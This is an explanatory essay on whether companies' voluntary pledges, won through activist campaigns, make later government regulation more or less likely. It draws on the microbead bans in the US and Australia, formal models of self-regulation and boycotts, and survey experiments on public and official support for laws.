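# Whether corporate campaign victories lead to government regulation or take its place

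## What a corporate campaign wins and how law can follow

A corporate campaign is an organised effort to make a company change its practices through boycotts, protests, publicity, or pressure from shareholders or staff. Groups that want better treatment of workers, forests or animals often run such campaigns instead of lobbying for a law. A successful campaign usually ends in a pledge, which is a public promise by a company or industry to do more than the law requires. Whether a pledge makes a law more or less likely is an open question. McDonnell (2021), a University of Pennsylvania researcher who studies activism against firms, suggests that reformers may need companies to champion a policy before it can pass, but that the ease of targeting firms may also weaken the long mobilisation that comprehensive reform requires.

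The history of plastic microbeads supports both views. Microbeads are tiny polyethylene grains that manufacturers used as an abrasive in face scrubs, soaps and toothpaste. They wash down the drain, pass through sewage works and reach lakes and seas, where fish mistake them for food. On 27 December 2012 Unilever, the maker of Dove and Vaseline, said that it would stop using them as a scrub in all its personal care products by 2015 (Associated Press, 2012). Beat the Microbead, which had campaigned for this, reports in *Global Impact* that L'Oréal, Colgate-Palmolive, Procter & Gamble, Johnson & Johnson and Beiersdorf made the same promise in 2013.

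In the United States, a law followed. Illinois banned microbeads in 2014, eight more states had some form of ban by December 2015, and that month Congress passed the Microbead-Free Waters Act. According to the Congressional Record (2015), Frank Pallone, the bill's sponsor, told the House that natural substitutes such as apricot seeds and walnut shells were already on the market, that several companies had announced phase-outs, and that the cosmetics industry supported the bill. CHPA (2015), a trade association whose members make acne washes and toothpastes, described the bill as building on the industry's own work. By these accounts, the pledges had shown that companies could afford to change, and Congress could write into binding law what they had already promised or begun to do.

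Australia had the same beads and many of the same brands, but its national government decided against a law. Environment ministers had raised the problem in February 2015. They asked officials to arrange a voluntary phase-out by July 2018 and said they would move to a ban if it failed. The industry association, Accord, identified 53 companies that had supplied products with microbeads. By December 2017, 50 of them had stopped or promised to. An independent survey of about 4,400 products in shops found that 94 per cent contained neither microbeads nor similar plastics. In May 2018 officials concluded in the Australian Government's *Assessment of the voluntary phase out of microbeads* (2018) that "regulation is not needed at this stage". This is the second account of pledges, in which a concession calms the public, or the officials who answer to it, and so makes a law less likely, later or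 weaker.

"Forestall" is a safer word here than "pre-empt", because federal preemption means national law overriding US state law. The microbead act also overrode state laws. Pallone said that he did not usually support preemption, but accepted it this time because the federal standard was stricter than any state's and would take effect sooner. Preemption can also remove protections. In June 2026, Amundson and Block (2026), two animal welfare campaigners, described the pork industry's attempt to have Congress override farm animal laws in California and Massachusetts. A Senate committee had just left the override out of its draft Farm Bill.

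### What a pledge is worth without a law

Private politics is political scientists' term for seeking change from companies directly instead of through government. David Baron, a Stanford political economist, introduced the subject in *Private Politics* (2003). He included in it competing for public support, bargaining over a settlement and maintaining any agreement the parties reach. *Going Head to Head* (2003), which he wrote for general readers, uses the example of Greenpeace's boycott of Coca-Cola before the 2000 Sydney Olympics. Greenpeace could have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress to ban hydrofluorocarbons, a family of greenhouse gases, in drinks machines. Instead, it distributed a poster of Coke's polar bears on a melting ice cap, and the company agreed to stop using the gases by the 2004 Athens games.

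Most campaigns make a specific demand and threaten harm if management refuses. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014) point out in *Private Politics and Public Interest* that the harm is usually to reputation. If the resulting agreement has no legal force, it lasts only if keeping it is in the signatories' interest, for instance because activists could credibly resume their campaign. After the Rana Plaza factory collapse killed more than 1,000 people in Bangladesh in 2013, over 70 companies, mostly European, signed a legally binding accord on building safety, while American retailers largely preferred a non-binding agreement.

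A pledge also doesn't bind firms that never made one. The Australian officials admitted that Accord had probably missed some companies outside its membership. *Beauty industry's microplastic pledges made public*, published by Resource, reports that in Britain, Tanya Cox of the conservation charity Fauna & Flora International welcomed the cosmetics firms' promises but still wanted legislation to "level the playing field". Campaigners who want both a pledge and a law have reason to care whether winning the first makes the second easier or harder to get.

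### The orders in which pledges and laws arrive

Pledges and laws can follow one another in several ways, and microbeads alone illustrate most of them.

- Pledge, then law: the big cosmetics firms promised to give up microbeads in 2012 and 2013, and Congress banned them in 2015.
- Pledge and no law: Australia's national government accepted the industry's phase-out in 2018 in place of a ban.
- Pledge, delay, then law: New South Wales banned microbeads in cosmetics in November 2022, by the Australian Marine Conservation Society's account, more than four years after the voluntary deadline.
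- Law first, pledges after: Accord began its campaign to recruit Australian companies in February 2017, on a timetable in line with the one already in American law, according to an industry notice on Chemycal.
- Law used against the pledge: a company can answer a boycott in court, since, as Daubanes and Rochet note, calls for one may breach rules on refusal to deal, discrimination or defamation.

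Australia appears three times in that list, which is a reason not to classify cases too early. In 2019 it would have looked like a case of a pledge preventing a law. By 2023 two states had legislated, the second when there was almost nothing left to ban. Western Australia's Department of Water and Environmental Regulation, in *Microbeads* (2023), reported that 99.3 per cent of the relevant products surveyed in 2020 were already free of microbeads. The department chose not to rely on the voluntary scheme because a ban covers every product, including those not yet on the market. National officials had used the pledge's success to argue against a law, but five years later that success meant a state could pass one at very little cost to business.

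### Why campaigners go to companies

Activists target companies chiefly because they expect little from legislatures. Baron writes in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* that activists were an important force behind the American social regulation of the 1970s, and that many of them turned from government to firms when that regulation slowed. Abito and colleagues cite a count showing that the United States had enacted no major environmental statute since 1990. They also quote Michael Brune, who ran the Rainforest Action Network and found companies "more responsive to public opinion than certain legislatures were".

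Legislation can be blocked even when the public supports it. In a 2018 survey of the United States, Brazil, Russia, India and China, almost three times as many people supported farm animal welfare laws as opposed them. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds animal welfare campaigns, says so few bills pass because legislatures typically send them to agriculture committees, where the members most hostile to reform sit. (A quarter of the European Parliament's agriculture committee were farmers.) Another reason it gives is that the industry mostly needs politicians to do nothing. Companies also have more money for lobbying. According to Daubanes and Rochet, US companies spent more than $36 billion on it between 2002 and 2014, while US non-governmental organisations spent $2.3 billion.

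Companies have some advantages over governments as campaign targets. In 2015 the catering firm Aramark was set to buy 230 million eggs, while the average American would eat about 258. A campaigner for the Humane Society of the United States told Fortune (2015) that a corporate policy, unlike a state law, does not simply move cruelty across a border. Maurer (2017) says that private bodies almost always act faster than governments. These advantages help explain results like the cage-free egg pledges, which more than 3,400 companies have made, according to Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025).

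Some campaigners aim from the start to change the law, and they pressure companies as a way to do it. Baron quotes a 2001 newspaper column in which Thomas Friedman scorns lobbying governments ("That takes forever") but then describes a chain of pressure that runs from drivers to petrol stations to oil companies, and finally to governments. Schwartz and Young defend this route in general terms in *Why Targeting Corporations and Government Institutions Can be More Effective*. They argue that large corporations are often central to making and carrying out policy, so a movement that makes it hard for them to operate as usual may persuade them to stop opposing a reform.

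### The missing comparison case

A pledge's effect on legislation is the difference between the chance of a law after the company concedes and the chance of the same law, in the same place and years, if the company had refused. Only one of these situations can be observed. Researchers could instead compare issues on which campaigners won pledges with issues on which they did not, but the campaigners' choice of targets would bias that comparison.

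Abito and colleagues observe that private regulation is especially common where public institutions are missing, underdeveloped or corrupt, and that the alternative is often no regulation at all. If few laws follow pledges in such places, the pledges may not be the reason. In a hypothetical case, a law has a 10 per cent chance on each of 100 issues where the legislature is blocked, and a 50 per cent chance on each of 100 issues where it is open. Campaigners win pledges on 80 of the blocked issues and 20 of the open ones, and the pledges have no effect on legislation. About 18 laws would then pass on the issues with pledges (8 from the blocked group and 10 from the open one), and about 42 on those without. Anyone comparing the totals would wrongly conclude that pledges more than halve the chance of a law.

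Other kinds of selection push the opposite way. A firm has most reason to pledge when it faces a regulatory threat, a believable prospect that government will act if companies do not. Malhotra (2019) reads the decision of JUUL, the maker of vaping devices, to restrict shop sales of sweet and fruity flavours as an attempt to head off a wider ban. If firms save their pledges for such moments, laws will often follow pledges that did nothing to bring them about, and perhaps pledges that delayed them. Campaigners also look for issues that are simple, morally compelling and attractive to the media, and bills on those issues have the best chance of passing. Failed campaigns are also easily forgotten. Baron says of boycotts that the ones we remember are generally the ones that worked. These distortions do not neatly cancel out, and nobody knows how large they are.

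A law that follows corporate pledges was not necessarily caused by them. When Massachusetts voters banned the sale of eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals, the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Humane Society Notches String of Big Wins Under Aggressive Leader* presented the vote as the next step after commitments from Walmart, McDonald's and the supermarkets. That may be right, but the group that had won the commitments also led the coalition behind the ballot measure, so a strong campaign could have produced both without one causing the other. Public concern can also produce both. Dauvergne (2018), in *The power of environmental norms*, describes activism against microbeads, public worry, voluntary phase-downs and government bans all surging from 2012 onwards, while the scientific evidence of harm was consolidating and corporate resistance was fairly weak. Under those conditions,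 a joint rise in pledges and laws is little evidence that one caused the other.

It is hard to tell how much corporate pledges contributed to the American ban on microbeads. By April 2015 five states had passed laws, two more bills were awaiting a governor's signature and 15 other legislatures were considering the matter, so some national rule looked likely even without Unilever's 2012 pledge. But the Democratic staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee noted in *Hearing on "Examining Microbeads in Cosmetic Products"* (2015) that the state laws had come largely from partnerships between environmental groups and industry. Firms already phasing out microbeads had little reason to fight those bills. The pledges may therefore have had their effect by helping the state laws pass, a year before Congress took up the question.

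### Evidence that can help

Grabs, Auld and Cashore, in *Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection* (2020), found that scholars with access to the same evidence disagree widely about what private rules can do and what role is left for public policy. Their answers depend largely on what each school of thought examines, such as the calculations of single firms or the distribution of power along a supply chain. Several methods can narrow the disagreement, each supplying the missing comparison in a different way.

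In a formal model, the modeller works out what each party would do with and without the pledge available, so the result is only as good as the choice of parties and motives. The model of Abito and colleagues has a firm and an activist who interact over three periods, but no legislature. It can show when a campaign makes a firm do more, but only models that include a government can show whether a law follows.

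Experiments create the comparison by changing what people know. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (where "preempt" means forestall), tested voters, activists and government officials. They asked people's views on a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, described voluntary steps companies might take, and then asked again. A blocked legislature cannot explain a change between the two answers. But such a study measures support for a law, and a legislature may ignore public support, as the farm animal bills show.

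Comparing countries gives more direct evidence about regulation. Unilever's pledge covered all its personal care products in both the United States and Australia, but only the United States passed a national ban on microbeads, so the pledge alone cannot have determined the outcome. The countries also differed in other ways. American manufacturers already faced several state laws, while Australian ministers had offered the industry a way to avoid a ban before most of its companies had made commitments.

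Documents can show which of these differences the participants had in mind. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's majority staff wrote in a 2015 memo that a national standard would spare manufacturers "a patchwork of State laws". The Personal Care Products Council, the cosmetics trade body, welcomed the House vote because it dealt with conflicting state and local restrictions, and said that its industry was ready to finish the phase-out by July 2017. These statements suggest that the pledges had made a federal ban easy for companies to accept and that the state laws had given them a reason to want one. But both statements were public and written to persuade, and a firm that pledged in order to stop a bill would be unlikely to say so in a press release. Internal memos and lobbying records deserve more weight where they are available.

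## Why a firm may pledge in order to avoid a law

Industry representatives sometimes admit that they make pledges to avoid regulation. Herbert Phillips, technical director of the American home appliance manufacturers' association, said that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". In 1995 six large Wall Street firms agreed to tighten their controls on the sale of derivatives, and the Wall Street Journal reported that they were trying to head off legal restrictions. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) quote both examples in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* and work out when such a move is profitable. The final version of their model appeared in the Journal of Law and Economics in 2000.

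The two groups in the model are the firms in a polluting industry and the citizens who buy the product and suffer from the pollution. The groups act in three stages.

1. The firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, which may be none.
2. Citizens see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government may require a further cut.
3. The firms decide how much to produce. The more pollution they have to cut, the higher their costs.

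Organising is costly for citizens. Before they spend anything on lobbying, they must find out what the pollution does to them and which remedies would work, and then agree on a plan. Firms have similar tasks, but Maxwell and colleagues set the firms' organising cost at zero because there are few firms and each can easily work out what a rule would cost it.

The firms think ahead to the second stage. Citizens will stay out of politics if

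benefit under the pledge ≥ benefit under the law − cost of getting the law.

The firms will make the pledge only if it leaves them at least as much profit as they would have under the law after paying for lobbying. Both conditions can hold at once because a political fight costs both sides money. A pledge can be weaker than the law and still satisfy citizens, since it spares them the expense of the fight.

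### How large the pledge must be

Suppose, for illustration, that cutting pollution by Z units is worth 10Z − Z²/2 to citizens, so each further unit is worth a little less than the one before. A law would cut pollution by 8 units, which is worth 48. If getting the law costs citizens 10, they gain 38 overall, the same as they would from a voluntary cut of about 5.1 units. If getting it costs only 2, the pledge has to be about 7.2 units, and if it costs nothing, the pledge must match the law. If it costs 48 or more, citizens would not seek a law even if the industry had done nothing, so no pledge is needed.

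This example fixes the law at 8 units, but in the paper's model a pledge also changes the law that citizens would get if they fought on. Firms that have already cut some pollution lobby harder because the next cut is more expensive, while citizens lobby less because they have less left to gain. The law then requires a smaller further cut. As long as neither side's lobbying has much influence on how well the other's works, this reduction is smaller than the amount firms have already cut, so the total cut rises. Citizens would therefore get more by fighting on, and firms must pledge more to persuade them to stop. The last column of the table assumes that each unit pledged adds a tenth of a unit to the total that citizens could win.

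| Cost to citizens of getting a law | Smallest sufficient pledge, law fixed at 8 units | Smallest sufficient pledge, if pledging raises the final total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 48 | 0 | 0 |

The top row shows why firms may prefer to fight. When citizens can get a law at no cost, the pledge would have to be 8.9 units, more than the 8 that the firms would face if they did nothing and lost. They would offer that much only if it saved them enough on lobbying. A campaign that grows stronger can therefore at first draw a pledge from firms that had felt safe without one, and the pledge they need to make keeps growing. Beyond some point, they may stop pledging and risk a fight in the legislature instead.

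Forestalling a law is also harder when firms act separately, because each would like its competitors to make the cuts that calm the public. Firms acting separately can still succeed when the necessary pledge is small, because each can see that its own refusal would bring on the law. But Maxwell and colleagues show that they succeed in fewer situations than an industry that coordinates. A trade association can coordinate firms, as Accord did when it recruited Australian companies to the microbead phase-out.

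### Toxic chemicals in American states

The paper tests one prediction of the model, that firms cut more pollution where the threat of regulation is greater. A 1986 law made American manufacturers report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals, and the public first saw the figures in June 1989. Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 of these chemicals, which they treat as unregulated, state by state from 1987 to 1992. Total releases fell by 40 per cent over those years.

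Nobody can observe a regulatory threat directly, so the three economists used a stand-in: the number of members of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, per thousand residents in each state. People who join such groups care about pollution and are already organised, so they can press for a law more easily. Membership averaged 2.2 per thousand and ranged from 0.3 to 8.2. Because pollution might affect who joins or where members choose to live, the economists used membership figures predicted from such things as education and voting instead of the actual counts.

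One more member per thousand was associated with a drop in toxic releases per dollar of industrial output equal to about 5 per cent of the average. States with more members also made larger reductions over the period. Montana was the only state where releases per dollar of output did not fall. The economists attribute this to citizens there still finding it too hard to organise, and they point to the Anaconda Copper company's former hold on the state's politics.

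Membership measures more than the threat of a law, though, because Sierra Club members can also boycott a company or embarrass it in the local press. Shareholders may also have put pressure on firms without any threat of a law. The paper cites a 1997 study by Konar and Cohen, which found that the firms whose share prices fell most when the figures were published went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

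The bigger gap is that the data don't cover legislation. They show that firms cleaned up more where environmental groups were strong, but the claim that cleaning up made states less likely to pass a law comes only from the model.

A federal programme raises a similar difficulty. In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut releases of the same 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, with no penalty for refusing. Releases of the 17 fell by 42 per cent between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22 per cent for the other chemicals that firms had to report. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the programme worked partly as a hint that regulation might follow. That may be so, but a feature in the magazine Resources (2007) notes that voluntary programmes mostly deal with pollutants for which legal authority may be hard to obtain. The model predicts weak pledges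 or none in those cases, so if a weak programme is not followed by a law, the reason may only be that a law was never likely.

### Whether citizens lose by it

Maxwell and colleagues argue that citizens whom a pledge keeps out of politics are better off than if the firms had done nothing and the citizens had fought for a law. The last column of the table shows why. Against an industry that has done nothing, citizens who fight end up with 48 − 10 = 38. Once the firms have pledged 5.3 units, fighting would bring the total to about 8.5 units, worth 48.9, and leave citizens with 38.9. They accept the pledge only if it is worth at least that much, so they end up 0.9 better off. The firms must gain too, or they would not have made the offer.

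The paper therefore advises competition authorities to let firms coordinate their pledges. It also advises governments to be wary of paying for consumer groups to take part in regulation, because firms may stop pledging if organising becomes too cheap for them.

But pollution is worse under the pledge, with a cut of 5.3 units instead of 8. Citizens gain only because they save the cost of politics, so the result applies only to people who would have paid that cost. Anyone who would have benefited from the law without helping to win it is worse off, because the law would have been worth 48 to them and the pledge is worth 38.9. In the model, the people who suffer the harm also campaign against it, which is not true of campaigns for hens or for children who work on cocoa farms.

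The claim also compares the pledge with the law that lobbying would have produced, and that law may be a poor one. By the paper's reasoning, it is weaker than it should be because citizens outnumber firms, so each citizen is more tempted to leave the lobbying to others. A pledge can move the outcome closer to the ideal or further from it.

The model's results also depend on citizens judging a pledge at its true value. In surveys, however, people's support for a law can fall when they merely read about voluntary steps. The model also treats firms as identical, so none can gain from a law that burdens its rivals. Real companies sometimes ask for regulation partly because they can gain this way.

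The welfare claim depends most on the assumption that the pledge is binding. According to a note in the paper, a commitment that firms can undo has no strategic effect. The paper's examples of binding commitments are cleaner equipment built into a factory, a contract that gives an environmental group control over how a company logs a forest, and advertising that permanently ties a company's image to its promise. A press release announcing a target five years away is much less binding than any of these. If citizens accept such a target and the company later drops it, they get neither the promised cut nor the law, and they must organise all over again.

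### Boycotts as a waiting contest

Citizens in that model can lobby, but they cannot pressure a company directly. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds boycotts. Its model has a firm, an activist group and a regulator, each of which can act at any time. The firm can permanently change its practice, the regulator can impose the change, and the activists can start or stop a boycott. The firm would rather not change, but it prefers changing voluntarily to being regulated, because regulation brings inspections and paperwork. The regulator also prefers a voluntary change, which saves the expense of making and enforcing a rule.

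In a country with no active regulator, a boycott reduces the firm's sales and uses up the activists' money and effort, so each side hopes the other will give in first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Egorov and Harstad concentrate on a version in which neither side can predict when the other will give in.

One odd result is that boycotts fail more often when activists care more about the issue. A devoted group will keep up a boycott even if the firm is unlikely to yield soon, so the firm can delay settling. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned for years against Citigroup's lending to loggers and miners. By Egorov and Harstad's account, the group was almost ready to give up when the bank's dealings with Enron damaged its reputation and gave it more reason to settle.

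In this setting, the firm's ability to regulate itself helps activists and hurts the firm, because it gives activists something to demand. They would gain nothing by boycotting a company that could not credibly promise to change.

An active regulator reverses the result. If regulating the firm is worth the trouble, the regulator would act at once if the firm could not change voluntarily. Because the firm can, the regulator is tempted to wait and save the expense, and a firm that expects the regulator to wait has no reason to hurry. But the firm also cannot be certain to change soon, since then the regulator would never act and the firm would have nothing to fear. In the only stable outcome, each side might act at any time, with some probability.

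Egorov and Harstad's 2015 version gives formulas for how long this takes. The change costs the firm c if it acts voluntarily and c + k if the regulator imposes it. A voluntary change is worth s to the regulator, and imposing it costs the regulator an extra q. If r is the discount rate, the firm changes voluntarily at a yearly rate of r(s − q)/q, and the regulator steps in at a yearly rate of rc/k.

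With a discount rate of 5 per cent, s = 4, q = 1, c = 2 and k = 1, the firm acts at a rate of 0.15 a year and the regulator at 0.10. The expected wait is four years, and the regulator imposes the change in 40 per cent of cases. If the regulator's extra cost doubles, the expected wait rises to nearly seven years and that share to two-thirds. A regulator with a higher extra cost is more willing to wait, and the firm takes advantage of this by delaying.

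The delay hurts activists, who would have had the change immediately if the firm had been unable to offer it voluntarily. The firm gains because it postpones the expense and may escape the extra burden of regulation. The regulator gains nothing on average, because the expected saving only makes up for the wait.

The value of a pledge to campaigners depends on what the government would otherwise have done. Giving the firm a chance to volunteer delays the campaign if officials were ready to act, but a voluntary change may be all the campaign can win if they were never going to.

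An active regulator also changes the purpose of a boycott. In the outcome that Egorov and Harstad emphasise, the regulator is more likely to step in during a boycott, but the firm is no more likely to give in. Activists then boycott a company to bring regulation closer. Groups in several countries boycotted Nestlé in the 1980s and 1990s over its marketing of infant formula. According to the 2013 version of Egorov and Harstad's paper, the company made minor concessions and went back on them, and in 2003 the Indian government effectively banned its promotion of breast-milk substitutes.

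This part of the theory is less convincing than the part about delay. The model assumes that the regulator does not care whether there is a boycott. The regulator acts faster during one only because activists would otherwise have no reason to continue it, and the solution requires them to be just willing to continue. The model also has another solution, in which the regulator does nothing during a boycott and the firm gives in faster. The result about delay holds without a boycott, and the game between the firm and the regulator has only one solution of the kind Egorov and Harstad study.

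Egorov and Harstad's *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (2018) uses a model to explain why activism and self-regulation are more common in the United States, and public regulation in Europe. It attributes the difference to competition, since American firms have a large home market and usually face more of it. When rivals sell nearly the same product, customers can easily join a boycott, and the firm may never win them back. When one company dominates, a boycott is hard on customers and the firm can withstand it, so a regulator is more likely to settle the matter.

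The paper's examples fit its argument. Shell sold much the same petrol as its rivals, and its German sales fell by as much as 40 per cent in 1995 during a boycott over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage platform. Shell gave in after two months. Nestlé, which dominated its industry, held out against a boycott for more than a decade. Four carriers dominate American air travel, and boycotts of them rarely gain much support.

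These are a few selected cases, and the contrast between the two continents was familiar before the model existed. The difficulty of passing laws in Congress would also lead American activists to target companies, whatever the level of competition.

### When a firm can break its word

In both models, a firm that has changed cannot change back. Glachant (2007), in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, removes that assumption, because most agreements between governments and polluters have no legal force. In his model a regulator negotiates with a polluter. If the polluter breaks the agreement, the regulator's only remedy is to ask Congress for a law, and the polluter can lobby Congress to weaken it.

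A firm in this position compares the cost of keeping its word with the cost of the later law, including lobbying. The later cost counts for less because it lies in the future. An earlier version, *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004), gives the condition as C(B) ≤ δ[C(L) + x(L)]. B is the cut the firm has promised, L is the cut a law would demand, C is the cost of making a cut and x is what the firm spends on lobbying. δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to future costs.

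In the earlier example, suppose that a cut of Z units costs the firm Z²/4 and that lobbying over the law would cost it 4. The law for 8 units then costs the firm 16 + 4 = 20, while the pledge of 5.1 units that kept citizens out of politics costs it about 6.5. If the firm gives future costs half the weight of present ones, breaking the pledge costs it the equivalent of 10, so it keeps the pledge. If it gives them 30 per cent of the weight, breaking the pledge costs the equivalent of 6, so the firm breaks it.

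The firm would sign the agreement in either case, because even a firm that intends to cheat gains by postponing the law. In the example, the cheating firm faces a cost of 6 instead of 20. The regulator knows this but doesn't know how much weight a particular firm gives to the future. It can ask for a cut so modest that even an impatient firm would make it, or ask for more and risk getting nothing until Congress acts.

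Glachant shows that if firms always kept their agreements, some agreement would always do better than the law, because a firm would accept a stricter standard to save the cost of lobbying. In the example, the firm would accept a standard as high as 8.9 units to avoid a law requiring 8. If firms can cheat, an agreement that does better than the law is no longer guaranteed.

Effective lobbying weakens the law, which makes an agreement look better by comparison. But the law is also the punishment for breaking the agreement, so a weaker law gives the firm less reason to comply. Glachant concludes in the published article that non-binding agreements can do better than legislation when lobbying is very effective, provided that the polluter and the regulator both give enough weight to the future.

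This still assumes that officials can get a law passed after the firm has broken its pledge. By then the public may have lost interest, or an election may have changed the legislature. Officials can reduce the risk by setting a deadline and a penalty in advance, as Australia's environment ministers did with microbeads. Without a deadline, officials have no obvious point at which to decide that a pledge has failed.

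A firm can also weaken the threat of a law by regulating itself before any negotiation begins. Fleckinger and Glachant (2011), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, found that self-regulation improves welfare if mandatory rules are the regulator's only tool, but reduces it if the regulator chooses a voluntary agreement. A modest early improvement gives the regulator less reason to push for a law, and so less to threaten the firm with in negotiations.

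## Experiments on whether pledges weaken support for a law

The formal models assume that people who want a law will stop asking for it if companies offer enough. Malhotra and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing people's support for a strict rule before and after they read about companies' voluntary steps. The rules covered six environmental issues, and one rule would have banned neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides that harm bees.

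The researchers surveyed 2,374 people affiliated with the American bird conservation group Audubon, 1,722 petition signers, 1,708 adults from the general public, and two samples of government officials (923 and 608 people).

The researchers randomly varied the pledge's breadth (the share of the industry that joins) and depth (how far it goes beyond existing law). Some people read that every company would take part and others that only half would, and the promised steps were either modest or demanding. Because each person read a randomly chosen version, a large difference between versions in how much people changed their ratings must come from the pledge itself.

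The table gives the results for deep pledges that the whole industry joined, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | Support for the strict rule before | Fall after reading about the pledge | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 69 | 20 | 49 |
| General public | 50 | about 10 | about 40 |
| Government officials | 39 | 11 | 28 |

Support fell most among Audubon affiliates, though it also started highest among them. As a share of its starting level, support fell by about 29 per cent among affiliates, 28 per cent among officials and 20 per cent among the public.

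When the whole industry joined, a shallow pledge reduced support for the law among the public and officials by nearly as much as a deep one. Only the Audubon affiliates clearly wanted a deeper pledge in return for their support. Pledges by half the industry had little effect on any group. A company that worries mainly about voters and officials therefore gains little by promising more than a modest change, if its competitors promise the same.

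### The last few companies

A follow-up survey of officials examined more closely how the share of companies joining a pledge affected support for the strict rule. Support fell by about 1 point when 55 per cent of companies joined, 5 points at 75 per cent, 8 points at 95 per cent and 13 points at 100 per cent. Raising participation from 95 to 100 per cent thus reduced support by about 5 points, compared with about 4 points for the increase from 55 to 75 per cent. These are rounded figures from one survey, so the exact size of the final drop is uncertain.

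One likely reason for the jump is that a law also binds firms that would never volunteer. Officials can see this advantage when a few companies stay out, but it seems to disappear once every company has joined, although any of them could still leave later.

This gives a trade association good reason to pursue the last few companies, and it gives each company some power over the rest, since one refusal can preserve the case for a law. Campaigners who want a law face an awkward choice, because they may be better off if most of an industry pledges than if all of it does, but the animals or workers they are trying to help would gain from every additional company. Officials don't always insist on full participation, though. Australian officials decided against a microbead ban when 94 per cent of the known companies had joined the phase-out, but they had said in advance that they would accept a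 successful voluntary scheme.

### From opinions to a decision

To estimate how such changes could affect policy, Malhotra and colleagues combined the groups' support in a weighted average. With equal weights, support for the strict rule falls from about 54 to about 43 after a broad but shallow pledge. If a government acted whenever this average was above 50, the pledge would have stopped the law.

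The result depends on the weights. If only officials' opinions counted, support for the strict rule would start at 39, and the rule would fail without any pledge. If only the Audubon affiliates' opinions counted, a deep pledge by the whole industry would leave support at 49, just below the midpoint, and a shallow pledge would probably leave it above the midpoint. No government decides by taking such an average. The calculation is useful mainly for showing that a pledge can matter without changing many minds if opinion is almost evenly divided.

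The rules in these experiments were also much stricter than the pledges. Someone who no longer wants a ban on all plastic packaging might still want a law that holds companies to the smaller steps they have promised. The experiments therefore tested whether a modest pledge can weaken support for a drastic law, but not whether it makes people less willing to make the pledge itself legally binding.

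### Tests with real companies

Three American law professors, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), later tested whether the effect would hold in more realistic conditions. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* used publicity from actual companies and the kinds of rule that legislators were debating. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, a common label for corporate efforts of this sort.) Its two experiments had more than 2,800 participants, in samples designed to represent the US population. The researchers registered both experiments in advance, which makes it harder to choose the analysis that gives the most striking result.

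One experiment concerned Coca-Cola and bottle bills, which make customers pay a deposit that is refunded when they return the bottle. Half the participants read about the company's pledges on plastic waste. Separately, some read that Coca-Cola supported the bill, some read that it opposed it, and some read nothing about its position. This required no deception, because the company has supported bottle bills in some places and opposed them in others.

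Reading about the pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. It improved participants' opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but did not make them more inclined to follow its advice on the bill. This is some evidence against the worry that companies use pledges to gain influence over public opinion and then use that influence to fight a law. The experiment did not test legislators who meet the company's lobbyists, and they may react differently.

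In the other experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids because few people have firm opinions about them, and because Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest fall in support on this issue. Participants read material from Walmart about its efforts, backed by the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, so that nobody would feel awkward about opposing it. Participants then gave their views on a ban for lawns and gardens, a full ban and a labelling rule.

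Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who had read about Walmart than among those who had not. When the researchers compared the same people's answers before and after reading, support was about 5 points higher afterward. Kim and colleagues consider a change of this size too small to matter in practice.

The researchers also asked participants what they believed about the company and the problem. The answers suggest that reading about Walmart's efforts changed support so little because it had two opposing effects. Readers thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, and people who believed this tended to support the rules more. But readers were also more likely to think that companies were already fixing the problem, and that belief tended to go with less support. Participants were randomly assigned to read about Walmart, but they weren't randomly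 assigned beliefs, so the link between beliefs and support is only a correlation.

Kim and colleagues then repeated the earlier test of a pledge by a whole industry, again asking the same people before and after. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, compared with about 10 points among the public in the original experiment.

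This is the most serious challenge to the original result, at least for the general public. One possible explanation is that corporate pledges had become so familiar by 2023 that people learned little from reading about another one. If so, pledges may have lowered support for regulation long before the experiment began, which the experiment could not detect. A simpler explanation is that the original effect on the public was smaller than it looked. When people answer the same question before and after reading a paragraph about voluntary action, some may guess that the paragraph is supposed to change their answer.

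### Support that rises after a company acts

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, had already found that pledges could increase support for a law. In two studies, they asked how a company's adoption of a disputed practice, such as cage-free eggs or sustainable forestry, affects support for legislation requiring it. The announcement might reduce support by persuading people that companies are already dealing with the problem, or increase it by drawing attention to a problem they had never thought of as a matter for the law.

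The studies found that announcements can increase support, but that the effect depends on the reader's politics. Kim and colleagues describe a moderate increase, particularly among conservatives. A conservative who distrusts animal welfare groups may take the same idea more seriously when it comes from a large company. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* describes research on the same question, using the example of whether McDonald's customers would support a ban on cages after the company gave up eggs from caged hens. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could cite companies' endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

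A Swiss survey experiment with 1,564 people, built around a national referendum on how companies behave abroad, found that about 60 per cent initially favoured state intervention. Corporate self-regulation reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it by much. A weak pledge may therefore do little to forestall a law if people can see that it is weak. Malhotra and colleagues found that modest pledges worked nearly as well as demanding ones, but they told participants that the whole industry would join, which a real industry would have to persuade people to believe.

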